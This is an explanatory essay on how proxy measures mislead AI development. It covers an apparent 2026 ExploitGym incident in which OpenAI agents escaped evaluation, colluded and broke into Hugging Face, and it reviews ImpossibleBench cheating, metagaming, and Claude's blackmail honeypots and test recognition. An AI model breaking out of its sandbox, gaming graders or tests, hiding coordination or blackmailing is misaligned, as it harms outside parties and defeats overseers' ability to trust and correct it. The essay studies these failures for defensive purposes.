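Large companies can afford many more environments. At the prices Barber and Denain report, 100,000 tasks would cost between $20 million and $200 million, and computing would add about $240 million by Mechanize's estimate. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Maintaining quality is harder. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Spending more also doesn't produce a reliable way to grade good judgement, such as choosing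 a research question that will matter years later.

Sutskever prefers to search for methods that generalise better. He argues that such methods must exist, because people learn mathematics and programming reliably from little data, and evolution cannot have prepared them for either. He said he had ideas about how to do this that he could not discuss, but he did discuss making more use of a *value function*, a model's running estimate of how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without playing to the end, and a value function could give a model similar early feedback in a long task. But Sutskever says it would only make learning faster, and that the same results are possible without it, so it would not solve generalisation by itself.

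Choosing the right tasks can also improve generalisation with existing methods. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models on five difficulty levels of MATH, the models trained on harder problems also did well on easier ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on maths tasks transfers less well to other skills than training on other tasks does. A company that chose tasks that transfer well could buy fewer environments and get more from each.

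A company could find out how many environments it needs by excluding one kind of work, such as filing expense reports, from training and using it only as a test. If the model improves at expense reports about as fast as at the work it practises, it is learning general skills from the existing environments. If it doesn't, the company will have to build environments and graders for each new kind of work, and find another way to train for work it cannot grade.

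## ExploitGym in July 2026: unsolved tasks and no accepted way to stop

Developers' choice of tasks also determines what a model can gain by admitting that it is stuck. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the choice of tasks and to behaviour that earlier training had rewarded.

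The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task gives the agent a program and a known security flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to take control of the program and retrieve secret text called a flag. These runs were evaluations, so the scores did not affect any model's weights. The agents pursued a high score anyway, probably because training had made that a habit.

### The 198 unsolved tasks

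Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had no correct answer from any OpenAI model. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. If every task had been equally likely to come up, the figure would have been about 22 percent.

Many of the tasks probably have no solution. ExploitGym uses flaws from real software, and some real flaws let an attacker crash a program but not control it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with the usual security protections switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. About 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks would then be impossible, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The creators may have overestimated the number of impossible tasks, or models may have obtained some flags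 earlier without using the named flaw, which OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

OpenAI also gave the agents very large reasoning budgets, so some could work for days. They rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they used more of their budget. Agents stopped once they solved their tasks, so those with unsolved tasks had longer, sometimes days, to find other agents and join in. The 93 percent figure is therefore harder to interpret, because it reflects both the impossible tasks and the time OpenAI allowed for them.

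The agents understood the task. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions clearly allowed agents to exploit only the named flaw. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

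### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that agents had increasingly looked for hidden files or grading code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI says such rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July, but it has not published an experiment that tests this.

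Rewards for cheating would explain why the agents looked for shortcuts, but not why they so rarely stopped. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests an explanation. In real work, a model that has run out of legitimate ideas on a programming task could tell the user it was stuck. But many training environments may have no simulated user, so saying "I can't do this" earns nothing. Only further attempts can earn a reward, so over many tasks the model learns never to stop.

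Adding a few impossible tasks to training might not be enough to teach a model when to stop. A developer could ask a model to edit a file that doesn't exist and reward it for saying so, but the model would find that problem within minutes. If training never includes a task that turns out to be impossible after days of work, the model may learn to report problems early on but keep going after a long effort. Environments from different suppliers may also reward different responses to the same problem, which would make persistence the safest habit.

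The post calls these ideas speculative and offers no direct evidence about companies' environments, but the agents' behaviour in July fits them. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to the misconduct, and none did so. One agent raised the idea in its reasoning and dismissed it with the words "No user." The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

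### Metagaming and the check that did not exist

In tabletop games, *metagaming* means using knowledge from outside the game's story. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the word for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This reasoning can be harmless, and it can also be wrong.

Some of the agents in July 2026 had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that the grader checks whether an agent has the right flag and whether it used the named flaw to get it. Most of the agents involved had already got the right flag by cheating. They expected to fail the second check, so they spent days looking for ways to understand or deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the intrusion at its busiest hour. It classified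 97 of them as interested in the grader, though the researchers did not check these classifications in detail.

OpenAI's own version of the grader checked only the flag, so the extra work could not have raised the agents' scores. An agent that cheated and submitted its flag immediately would have passed, which meant the score had a serious proxy gap as a measure of hacking skill. However, a stricter grader might not have prevented the intrusion, since the agents went to such lengths because they believed the grader was strict. A second check makes the score more accurate, but cheating is still the only way to pass an impossible task.

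OpenAI had already seen metagaming increase during the training of o3, a model released in 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported in March 2026 that it rose during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, even in tests where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare over the same period, so a model can learn to think about its grader without often cheating it successfully.

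Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of attempts with metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In another test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the larger drop in metagaming meant the model had stopped thinking about graders or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

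*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* isolates the conflict between pleasing a grader and following instructions. The prompt gave the model a direct instruction and a hint that it would earn reward by answering with an odd number instead. The experiment compared early and late versions of o3 from the same training stage, along with the released model. The late version followed the hint most often.

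Further variations made simple confusion an unlikely explanation:

- The model ignored the hint when the label "reward" became "cost" or "loss", but increasingly followed it over training when the label was "score" or "grade".
- The late version still followed the hint when it had to decode it from an obscure programming language.
- It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it.
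- A warning that people would review its reasoning did not stop it completely. In some attempts it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

The released o3 followed the hint less often, probably because of safety training. The test is artificial, and the July incident involved newer models, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in more recent training runs. The experiment still shows that training meant to improve a model's abilities can also make it favour signs of reward over people's instructions.

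### Missing safeguards

The choice of tasks and rewards does not fully explain the incident, because OpenAI also ran the evaluation without many of the protections it gives customers. It later built a test to measure how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but was not using it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat,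 and better safeguards could probably have stopped the agents before they harmed anyone outside the company.

### ImpossibleBench: any pass is a cheat

An incident with so many causes cannot show how much difference a way to stop would have made. A controlled experiment from the previous year comes closer. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took ordinary programming tasks and deliberately made their tests contradict the instructions, a fault that SWE-bench Verified has by accident. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter ones from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and made two impossible versions of each:

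- In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong answer. For example, the instructions ask for a count that should be 2, but the test expects 3.
- In the *conflicting* version, the tests demand two different results from the same input.

Under the instructions, the model had to follow the written description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheated.

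GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that would compare as equal to anything. Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty alone does not explain cheating well. This may be because cheating also requires an understanding of the code.

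The original set-up gave the models little chance to stop. Although the instructions told them to, a model that submitted no passing solution received a message about the failed tests and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then added a real exit. If a model found an error in the task, it could submit a phrase asking for human help, and the attempt would end immediately. These are the results on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

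| Model | Cheating without an exit (%) | Cheating with an exit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| o3 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | Much smaller reduction |

Performance on the normal tasks fell only slightly, so the models were not using the exit to avoid ordinary work. The exit required no further training, which suggests the two OpenAI models could often recognise an impossible task but kept trying because the set-up required it. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated mostly by editing the tests, and making them read-only worked better for that model.

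Clearer instructions also helped, but less reliably. Strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

ImpossibleBench has flaws too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to study models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files were broken, some so badly that they would not compile. A model that fails a broken task may not have chosen honesty, so the published rates are less precise than they look. This fault probably does not explain the large effect of the exit, because both conditions used the same tasks.

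An accepted way to stop may work less well when agents work alongside others that cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cheating can spread between agents, based on tests of 20,111 agents from six leading models on programming problems from ImpossibleBench. Cheating spread even though every agent could write "ABORT" and explain why the task was impossible. The July agents could also read messages from others that were already cheating.

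### Rewards for stopping, and giving up too soon

OpenAI's main remedy for this part of the problem is to change what training rewards. It is expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how an agent completed a task. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The size and conditions of that reward matter. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for solving a task and 0.2 points whenever it stops and says the task is impossible. On a training task the model solves only 2 or 3 percent of the time, stopping would earn about seven to ten times as many points on average as trying, so the model would learn to give up before it learned to solve such tasks.

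Rewarding a model for stopping only when the task is impossible removes that incentive. On a solvable task, stopping would score nothing, and trying would still score 0.02 or 0.03 points on average. But the developer then has to identify the impossible tasks, and repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. OpenAI later tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, and it legitimately solved 1.3 percent of them. A grader that treated every unsolved task as impossible could have rewarded Astra for giving up on problems it could solve. The same mistake in mathematics would teach models to avoid open problems.

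Developers can create tasks that they know are impossible, as Zhong and colleagues did, but models may learn to recognise the artificial ones. Natural cases are harder to judge. Suppose 35 percent of tasks are impossible, and each day of work solves half of the solvable tasks that remain. The chance that an unsolved task is impossible is then

- 35 percent at the start
- 0.35/(0.35 + 0.325), or about 52 percent, after one day
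- about 68 percent after two days
- about 90 percent after four days.

A model that gives up on the first morning will abandon many solvable tasks, while one that continues for a week will mostly waste computing power. Even with a perfect grader, a model could use its whole budget and still receive the reward for stopping at the end. That would give it days to try cheating, so developers also need to limit or penalise the time a model uses, and penalise forbidden actions.

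Astra's results are encouraging but do not show how well the new rewards work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built after the incident. It used very difficult ExploitGym tasks, with a second copy of the flag planted in a system that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did. During training, OpenAI penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions but did not train it on planted flags like these.

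An agent that gave up immediately would also have a perfect record on this test. Astra does not seem to have achieved its record that way, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4 percent on ExploitGym as a whole, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also a more capable model, so it could still be giving up too soon on some tasks. Reporting how often a model stops on solvable tasks, separately from how often it cheats on impossible ones, would show whether this is happening.

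Astra also did a lot of metagaming in the test with planted flags, mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. It may behave less carefully when a task does not look like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tasks where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour in real systems could differ.

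In the institute's tests, Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81 percent). But it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27 percent), in some cases after recognising that no person had answered.

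## Claude's safety training: missing situations and training on the test

OpenAI did not train Astra on planted flags, so it could still use them to test the model. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had trained two of its Claude models on scenarios built like its own safety tests. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then passed those tests almost perfectly, but the training had made its results much weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

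Anthropic did nearly all of Claude 4's safety training in ordinary chat, and made a second mistake when it tried to correct that choice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes both mistakes and the training data that eventually worked better.

### Safety training without tools

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model handles a company's email, which reveals that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Later scenarios gave models a chance to sabotage a rival AI's research or to frame a user for a serious crime. Researchers call staged temptations like these *honeypots*.

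These rates do not measure how often Claude would blackmail anyone in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the original study, explains that its tests deliberately left models no other way to achieve their goals. Models preferred ethical options when they had them, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the tests exposed a kind of situation that safety training had not prepared the models for.

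Almost all of Claude 4's safety data came from conversations in which the model could only reply with text. In the tests, it could also use *tools*, which are programs that let a model act, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. Anthropic had in effect used good behaviour in chat as a proxy for good behaviour in general. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents.

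### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes:

1. The safety training was rewarding misconduct by mistake.
2. Training for other abilities was producing misconduct as a side effect.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that gaps in Claude's safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. On this account, Claude treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Its pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction, and many of the AI characters in it behave badly.

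Several experiments support this. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of fiction about AI characters who behave well, none of which targeted blackmail or the other tests. After the same ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than a copy not trained on the stories.

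The researchers also tracked small models through reinforcement learning. If the safety training had been rewarding misconduct, the rate of misconduct should have risen, but it fell, even in a model without any of the new data. In the shorter account, Anthropic describes a scaled-down run of its usual safety training in which the rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off. The old training was therefore reducing misconduct, but not by enough.

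This is good evidence that safety training did not reward misconduct. It is weaker evidence that the misconduct was not a side effect of other training, because the reinforcement-learning runs used environments aimed at harmlessness and not, for example, programming tasks. The stories show that changing what a model learned about AI characters can reduce misconduct, but they don't establish what originally caused it. The experiment with names supports the gap explanation more directly.

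### Training on scenarios like the test

The team first tried to fix this by training on the missing situations. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers collected responses to these scenarios and had a language model discard those in which the AI acted unethically. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts.

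Its average rate of misconduct across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation. Choosing transcripts with the *preference model*, the grader that Anthropic used in training on human feedback, worked even less well. The researchers think that this grader, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

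The researchers got much better results by changing the explanations in the responses. While collecting responses, they added instructions to the prompt to do things like oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the scenarios and the improved responses.

Two transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an AI that handles ship repairs analyses a rival system's safety record at length, then briefly rules out sabotaging the rival because that would compromise its own integrity. In the other, written with them, an AI could alter performance data to avoid an unfair decision. It works through its obligations, concludes that this would be falsification, and plans to challenge the decision openly. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains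 its reasons much more fully.

Training on responses of the second kind reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues still distrust this approach. They report that simply training a model to behave well in test-like dilemmas reduced its misconduct on the honeypots but not in separate automated audits, in which another AI puts the model in many different situations. The honeypots had therefore become less useful as a warning of misconduct elsewhere.

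Some invented numbers show how much a warning can lose. Suppose half of a company's experimental models have a general tendency to misbehave as agents. The test catches 90 percent of these models and passes all the good ones. The chance that a model which passes has the tendency is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9 percent.

Now suppose the company trains every model on test-like scenarios. The tendency remains, but the test catches only 10 percent of the models that have it. The chance becomes

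0.45/(0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47 percent.

Passing the test now tells the company almost nothing, since half of its models had the tendency to begin with.

Safety training can fix the behaviour that a test covers and leave other misbehaviour in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and had begun to misbehave more generally. The researchers tried to repair it by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. It then gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when the researchers added a prompt resembling the original coding data.

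### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In Kutasov and colleagues' "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

In one example, a security specialist for a power grid says attacks are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Staff must approve any countermeasure that might affect more than 10 percent of the network's capacity, because an automated response once accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. The specialist asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to pick a number and says the decision belongs to people who know the grid, including its managers and perhaps its regulators. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

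Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Average misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 | About 3 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning and more data | 85 | About 1 |
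| Difficult advice | 3 | About 1 |

This result depended on how Claude rewrote the answers, not just on the form of the conversations. To make the dataset, Claude drafted and revised each user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped revising the questions, the trained model's misconduct rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training.

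Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers work because they teach the reasons for good behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, one model trained this way considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had the right to change direction. But rewriting can also make an answer clearer, more careful and more consistent, and the experiment does not separate these effects from that of giving reasons.

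The advice-trained model also had the best overall misconduct score on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data. This result matters more than the tie on the honeypots, because the researchers had used the honeypots to compare many versions of their datasets. The honeypots therefore influenced development even when the training data contained no similar scenario, and some of the winning dataset's low score on them may be due to luck or a good fit to those three tests. The broader assessment is a more independent check, though Anthropic's researchers built that too.

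### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with more stories about well-behaved AIs. In one set of experiments, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate was higher than 22 percent because these were different models and the figure covers only blackmail. This method needed far more data than training on the advice conversations did. One collection had more than 300 million tokens, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more.

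Throughout later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, small models that had first trained on the constitution documents kept their lead over a model that had not seen them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of the different methods added up, so a developer can use more than one.

The researchers changed the reinforcement-learning environments used for safety, which took far fewer resources. In most of these environments, a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into helping, with no system prompt or a very simple one. The researchers added descriptions of tools and wrote longer and more varied system prompts, but did not change the users' messages. The tools were never useful for the task, and the model was always talking to a person.

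Performance on the honeypots improved faster during training when the researchers mixed these environments with the originals. The article's introduction calls the reduction in misconduct substantial, but its detailed results call the improvement "small but significant". Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed. Still, it shows that safety training can carry over better when it varies features that should not affect the right answer, much as moving a few coins helped in CoinRun.

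### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action on two of about 52,000 prompts from Anthropic's honeypot tests.

The model also often remarked that it was being tested, a form of the metagaming seen later in the ExploitGym agents. It did this, or refused because it suspected a test, in about 13 percent of Anthropic's automated audits. The UK's AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6 percent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deception, found clear references to testing in 58 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. The figure was over 80 percent on scenarios very similar to those used in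 training.

Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when the institute asked directly whether a situation was a test, so it may not have been better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic concludes that the model could probably recognise tests from early in the later stage of its training, but that it considered the possibility of being tested more readily as training went on.

To find out whether this changed its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity when it read "The following is a fictional scenario" and when it read the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern associated with fiction. They then suppressed this pattern while the model worked through a honeypot, and did the same with 13 other patterns related to tests or fiction.

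On 100 scenarios similar to its training data, the unaltered model never misbehaved. For most of the patterns, suppression led to misconduct in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Suppressing random patterns led to none, so the misconduct was probably not just a result of general damage to the model. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of scenarios.

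With only 100 scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference between 9 and 11 percent, so recognising the test might account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on these scenarios. But the 8 to 9 percent figure is the worst result from 14 patterns, so it may overstate the effect of any one of them. The method could also understate the effect, because it made the model mention tests less often but did not always stop it from recognising them.

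Results on other tests suggest that the improvement was real. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was being tested and never misbehaved. When researchers suppressed the patterns, its misconduct rate rose to only a few percent, compared with Sonnet 4's rate of over 40 percent. In the test about framing someone for a crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10 percent of the time, and it never misbehaved, whatever the researchers suppressed. When Anthropic filtered the most unrealistic messages out of its automated audits, signs of test recognition fell by about 25 percent, but misconduct rose by only about 5 percent.

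Outside observers disagreed about how much the model's recognition of tests mattered. Alexa Pan, writing on the Alignment Forum, concluded that it seemed to make Sonnet 4.5 appear meaningfully better behaved in alignment tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* accepts that it had some effect but argues that it was not the main cause of the improvement, because the model also improved when it had no way to know it was being tested. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the effect varied by test and was largest in the scenarios most like the training data.

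Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. The company suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. When suppressing the patterns led to misconduct, the model was most often complying with harmful instructions or following the scenario's cues, rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. But even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, such a reminder makes a test misleading, because a model in a real company's email system may not get one.

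Anthropic judged the problem too serious to publish the full results for Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, quoted by Willison, the suite had only three basic scenarios with many variants, the model often said they were tests, and the company did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic's 2026 summary still counts Haiku 4.5 as the first in an unbroken series of Claude models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good behaviour in general.

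Training at OpenAI had a similar combination of effects. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that teaching o3 and o4-mini to reason about safety rules cut scheming (covertly working against developers' wishes) about thirtyfold. The models also became more aware of their situation during this training, which makes it harder to tell how much of the reduction would hold outside tests.

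### Later models without the test-like data

Anthropic replaced the test-like scenarios with requests for advice when it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models misbehave much less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet's training data. This fits the laboratory results, but Anthropic also changed other data, environments and rewards between these models, so the comparison does not show how much the advice data contributed.

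Removing the scenarios did not stop the model from recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that an early version mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, but that the rate rose during training to a similar level. Anthropic suspects this was partly because it trained the model to think carefully about why a user might have written a prompt, and testing is one possible reason.

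Recognising tests seemed to affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. When researchers suppressed patterns related to testing, Opus 4.5's rates of research sabotage and framing stayed the same, and its rate of blackmail rose slightly under some of the interventions. The methods differed from those used on Sonnet 4.5, so the results are only roughly comparable. Anthropic stopped treating these honeypots as its main evidence about the risk of such misconduct.

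Anthropic also reviewed its tests for Claude Opus 4.6 for problems of this kind. In a risk report, it cites Goodhart's law and warns that tests predict behaviour in new situations less well when they closely resemble training environments. It says it knew of no test data in the training set and had not built near-copies of public tests for training. Many of its own tests generate new scenarios for each run, so a model cannot memorise them, but it could still learn to recognise the kind of scenario the generator tends to produce.

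More realistic scenarios may help. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic based some of its audits on real work inside the company and used the same instructions and tools its programmers use. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Developers can also avoid relying on old tests by searching for new failures. In July 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up to the blackmail study, based on a wide search through simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a code change and gave transcripts false labels. These cases show how much misconduct a blackmail test can miss, but they do not measure how well Claude's new training works, because the models came from several developers.

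The training results may not apply elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and all of them depended on Anthropic's own data, constitution and tests. Anthropic has used the methods on every model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence of how the effect changes with model size. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that good advice and stories would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, so developers would still have to fix the rewards.

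### When to train directly on a test

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on some narrow problems, such as a particular *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose users discover that a model will answer dangerous questions written in a certain cipher. The developers want the model to refuse such questions, and they can test it with more of them. Because the proxy is almost the same as the goal, training on the test can fix the flaw itself. The developers should still use new questions for the final check, and make sure that the model hasn't started refusing harmless messages in the same cipher.

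The blackmail scenario, by contrast, was meant to show what Anthropic's models would do in all the other situations where they could gain by doing wrong, since few customers will ever put an AI in that exact scenario. Training on near-copies of the scenario makes it useless as a test of that broader behaviour, and the developers then need a new one.

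## What the cases share, and which remedies carry over

In all eight cases, developers optimised or selected for a measurable proxy for a goal they could not measure. The cases differ in how the proxy diverged from the goal and in what revealed the gap.

| Case | What developers chose | Proxy | Intended goal | Loop | Main mechanism | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Shared public test sets | Accuracy on those images | Recognise new images | Development | Regressional, but weak | New test sets and Kaggle's private scores, which showed little overfitting |
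| Confident false answers | Right-or-wrong scoring | Share of right answers | Tell the truth and admit ignorance | Development, and training where the score is the reward | Causal | Counting wrong answers separately from declined ones |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings and A/B tests | User approval | Be helpful and honest | Both | Causal | Users' complaints |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | A customised version, after many private tests | Visitors' votes | A useful model for people to download | Development | Regressional and causal | Users' comparisons with the released model |
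| SWE-bench Verified | Tests written for one known fix | Passing the tests | Repairs good enough to merge | Development | Causal | Audits and maintainers' reviews |
| Benchmark-like training environments | Tasks that a program can grade | Scores on such tasks | Skill at real work | Both | Causal | Giving every model the same practice |
| ExploitGym | Unsolved tasks with no accepted way to stop | Capturing the flag | Use permitted means, or stop | Training, in earlier runs | Adversarial | The break-in at Hugging Face |
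| Claude's safety training | Chat data, then scenarios like the tests | Good behaviour in chat, then on the tests | Good behaviour everywhere | Training | Extremal, then causal | Tests with tools, then broader audits |

Choosing one main mechanism takes some judgement. From Arena's side, for example, Meta was an adversary with its own aims. Causal Goodhart at least partly explains six of these cases. Guessing, flattery, memorised function names and practice on similar questions can all raise a score without equally improving what the score is supposed to measure.

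### Mistakes, incentives and changed models

Some of the gaps were honest mistakes. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, and Anthropic had no reason to want safety training that worked only in chat. Meta, by contrast, gained publicity from a high score for a model that people could not download. The GPT-4o update falls in between. OpenAI did not want to release a flattering model, but it wanted people to come back every day, and the flattering version did well on that measure.

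A developer's motives affect which remedies can work. Developers who chose a poor test by mistake will usually adopt a better one if it is offered, but those who profit from the gap between test scores and real performance have to be held to a rule that outsiders enforce, such as Arena's requirement that the tested model and the released model be identical.

It also matters whether the proxy changed the model or only misled the people who read the score. The unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected good patches, but using them for evaluation did not make any model write worse code. The luck in choosing the best of 27 versions also affected only the score. In such cases, correcting the score solves the problem. In the GPT-4o update, user ratings were part of the training reward, so the model had changed and OpenAI had to withdraw it. The agents in the ExploitGym incident had probably learned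 in earlier training to look for shortcuts, and a better grader at the time of the incident would not have removed that habit. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, training on test-like scenarios probably improved the model but made the test less reliable.

The image benchmarks did better partly because researchers had few ways to raise a score without building a better classifier. Most of them trained on the same fixed images, so they could not add thousands of practice questions or accidentally include the answers. A classifier only outputs a label, so it cannot search for an answer key or edit the grader. The proxy was also close to the goal, since researchers wanted models that could name what was in a photograph and the test measured that. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and their models can run programs and browse the internet, so benchmarks for these models need protection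 that ImageNet did not.

### Reviewing what a benchmark measures

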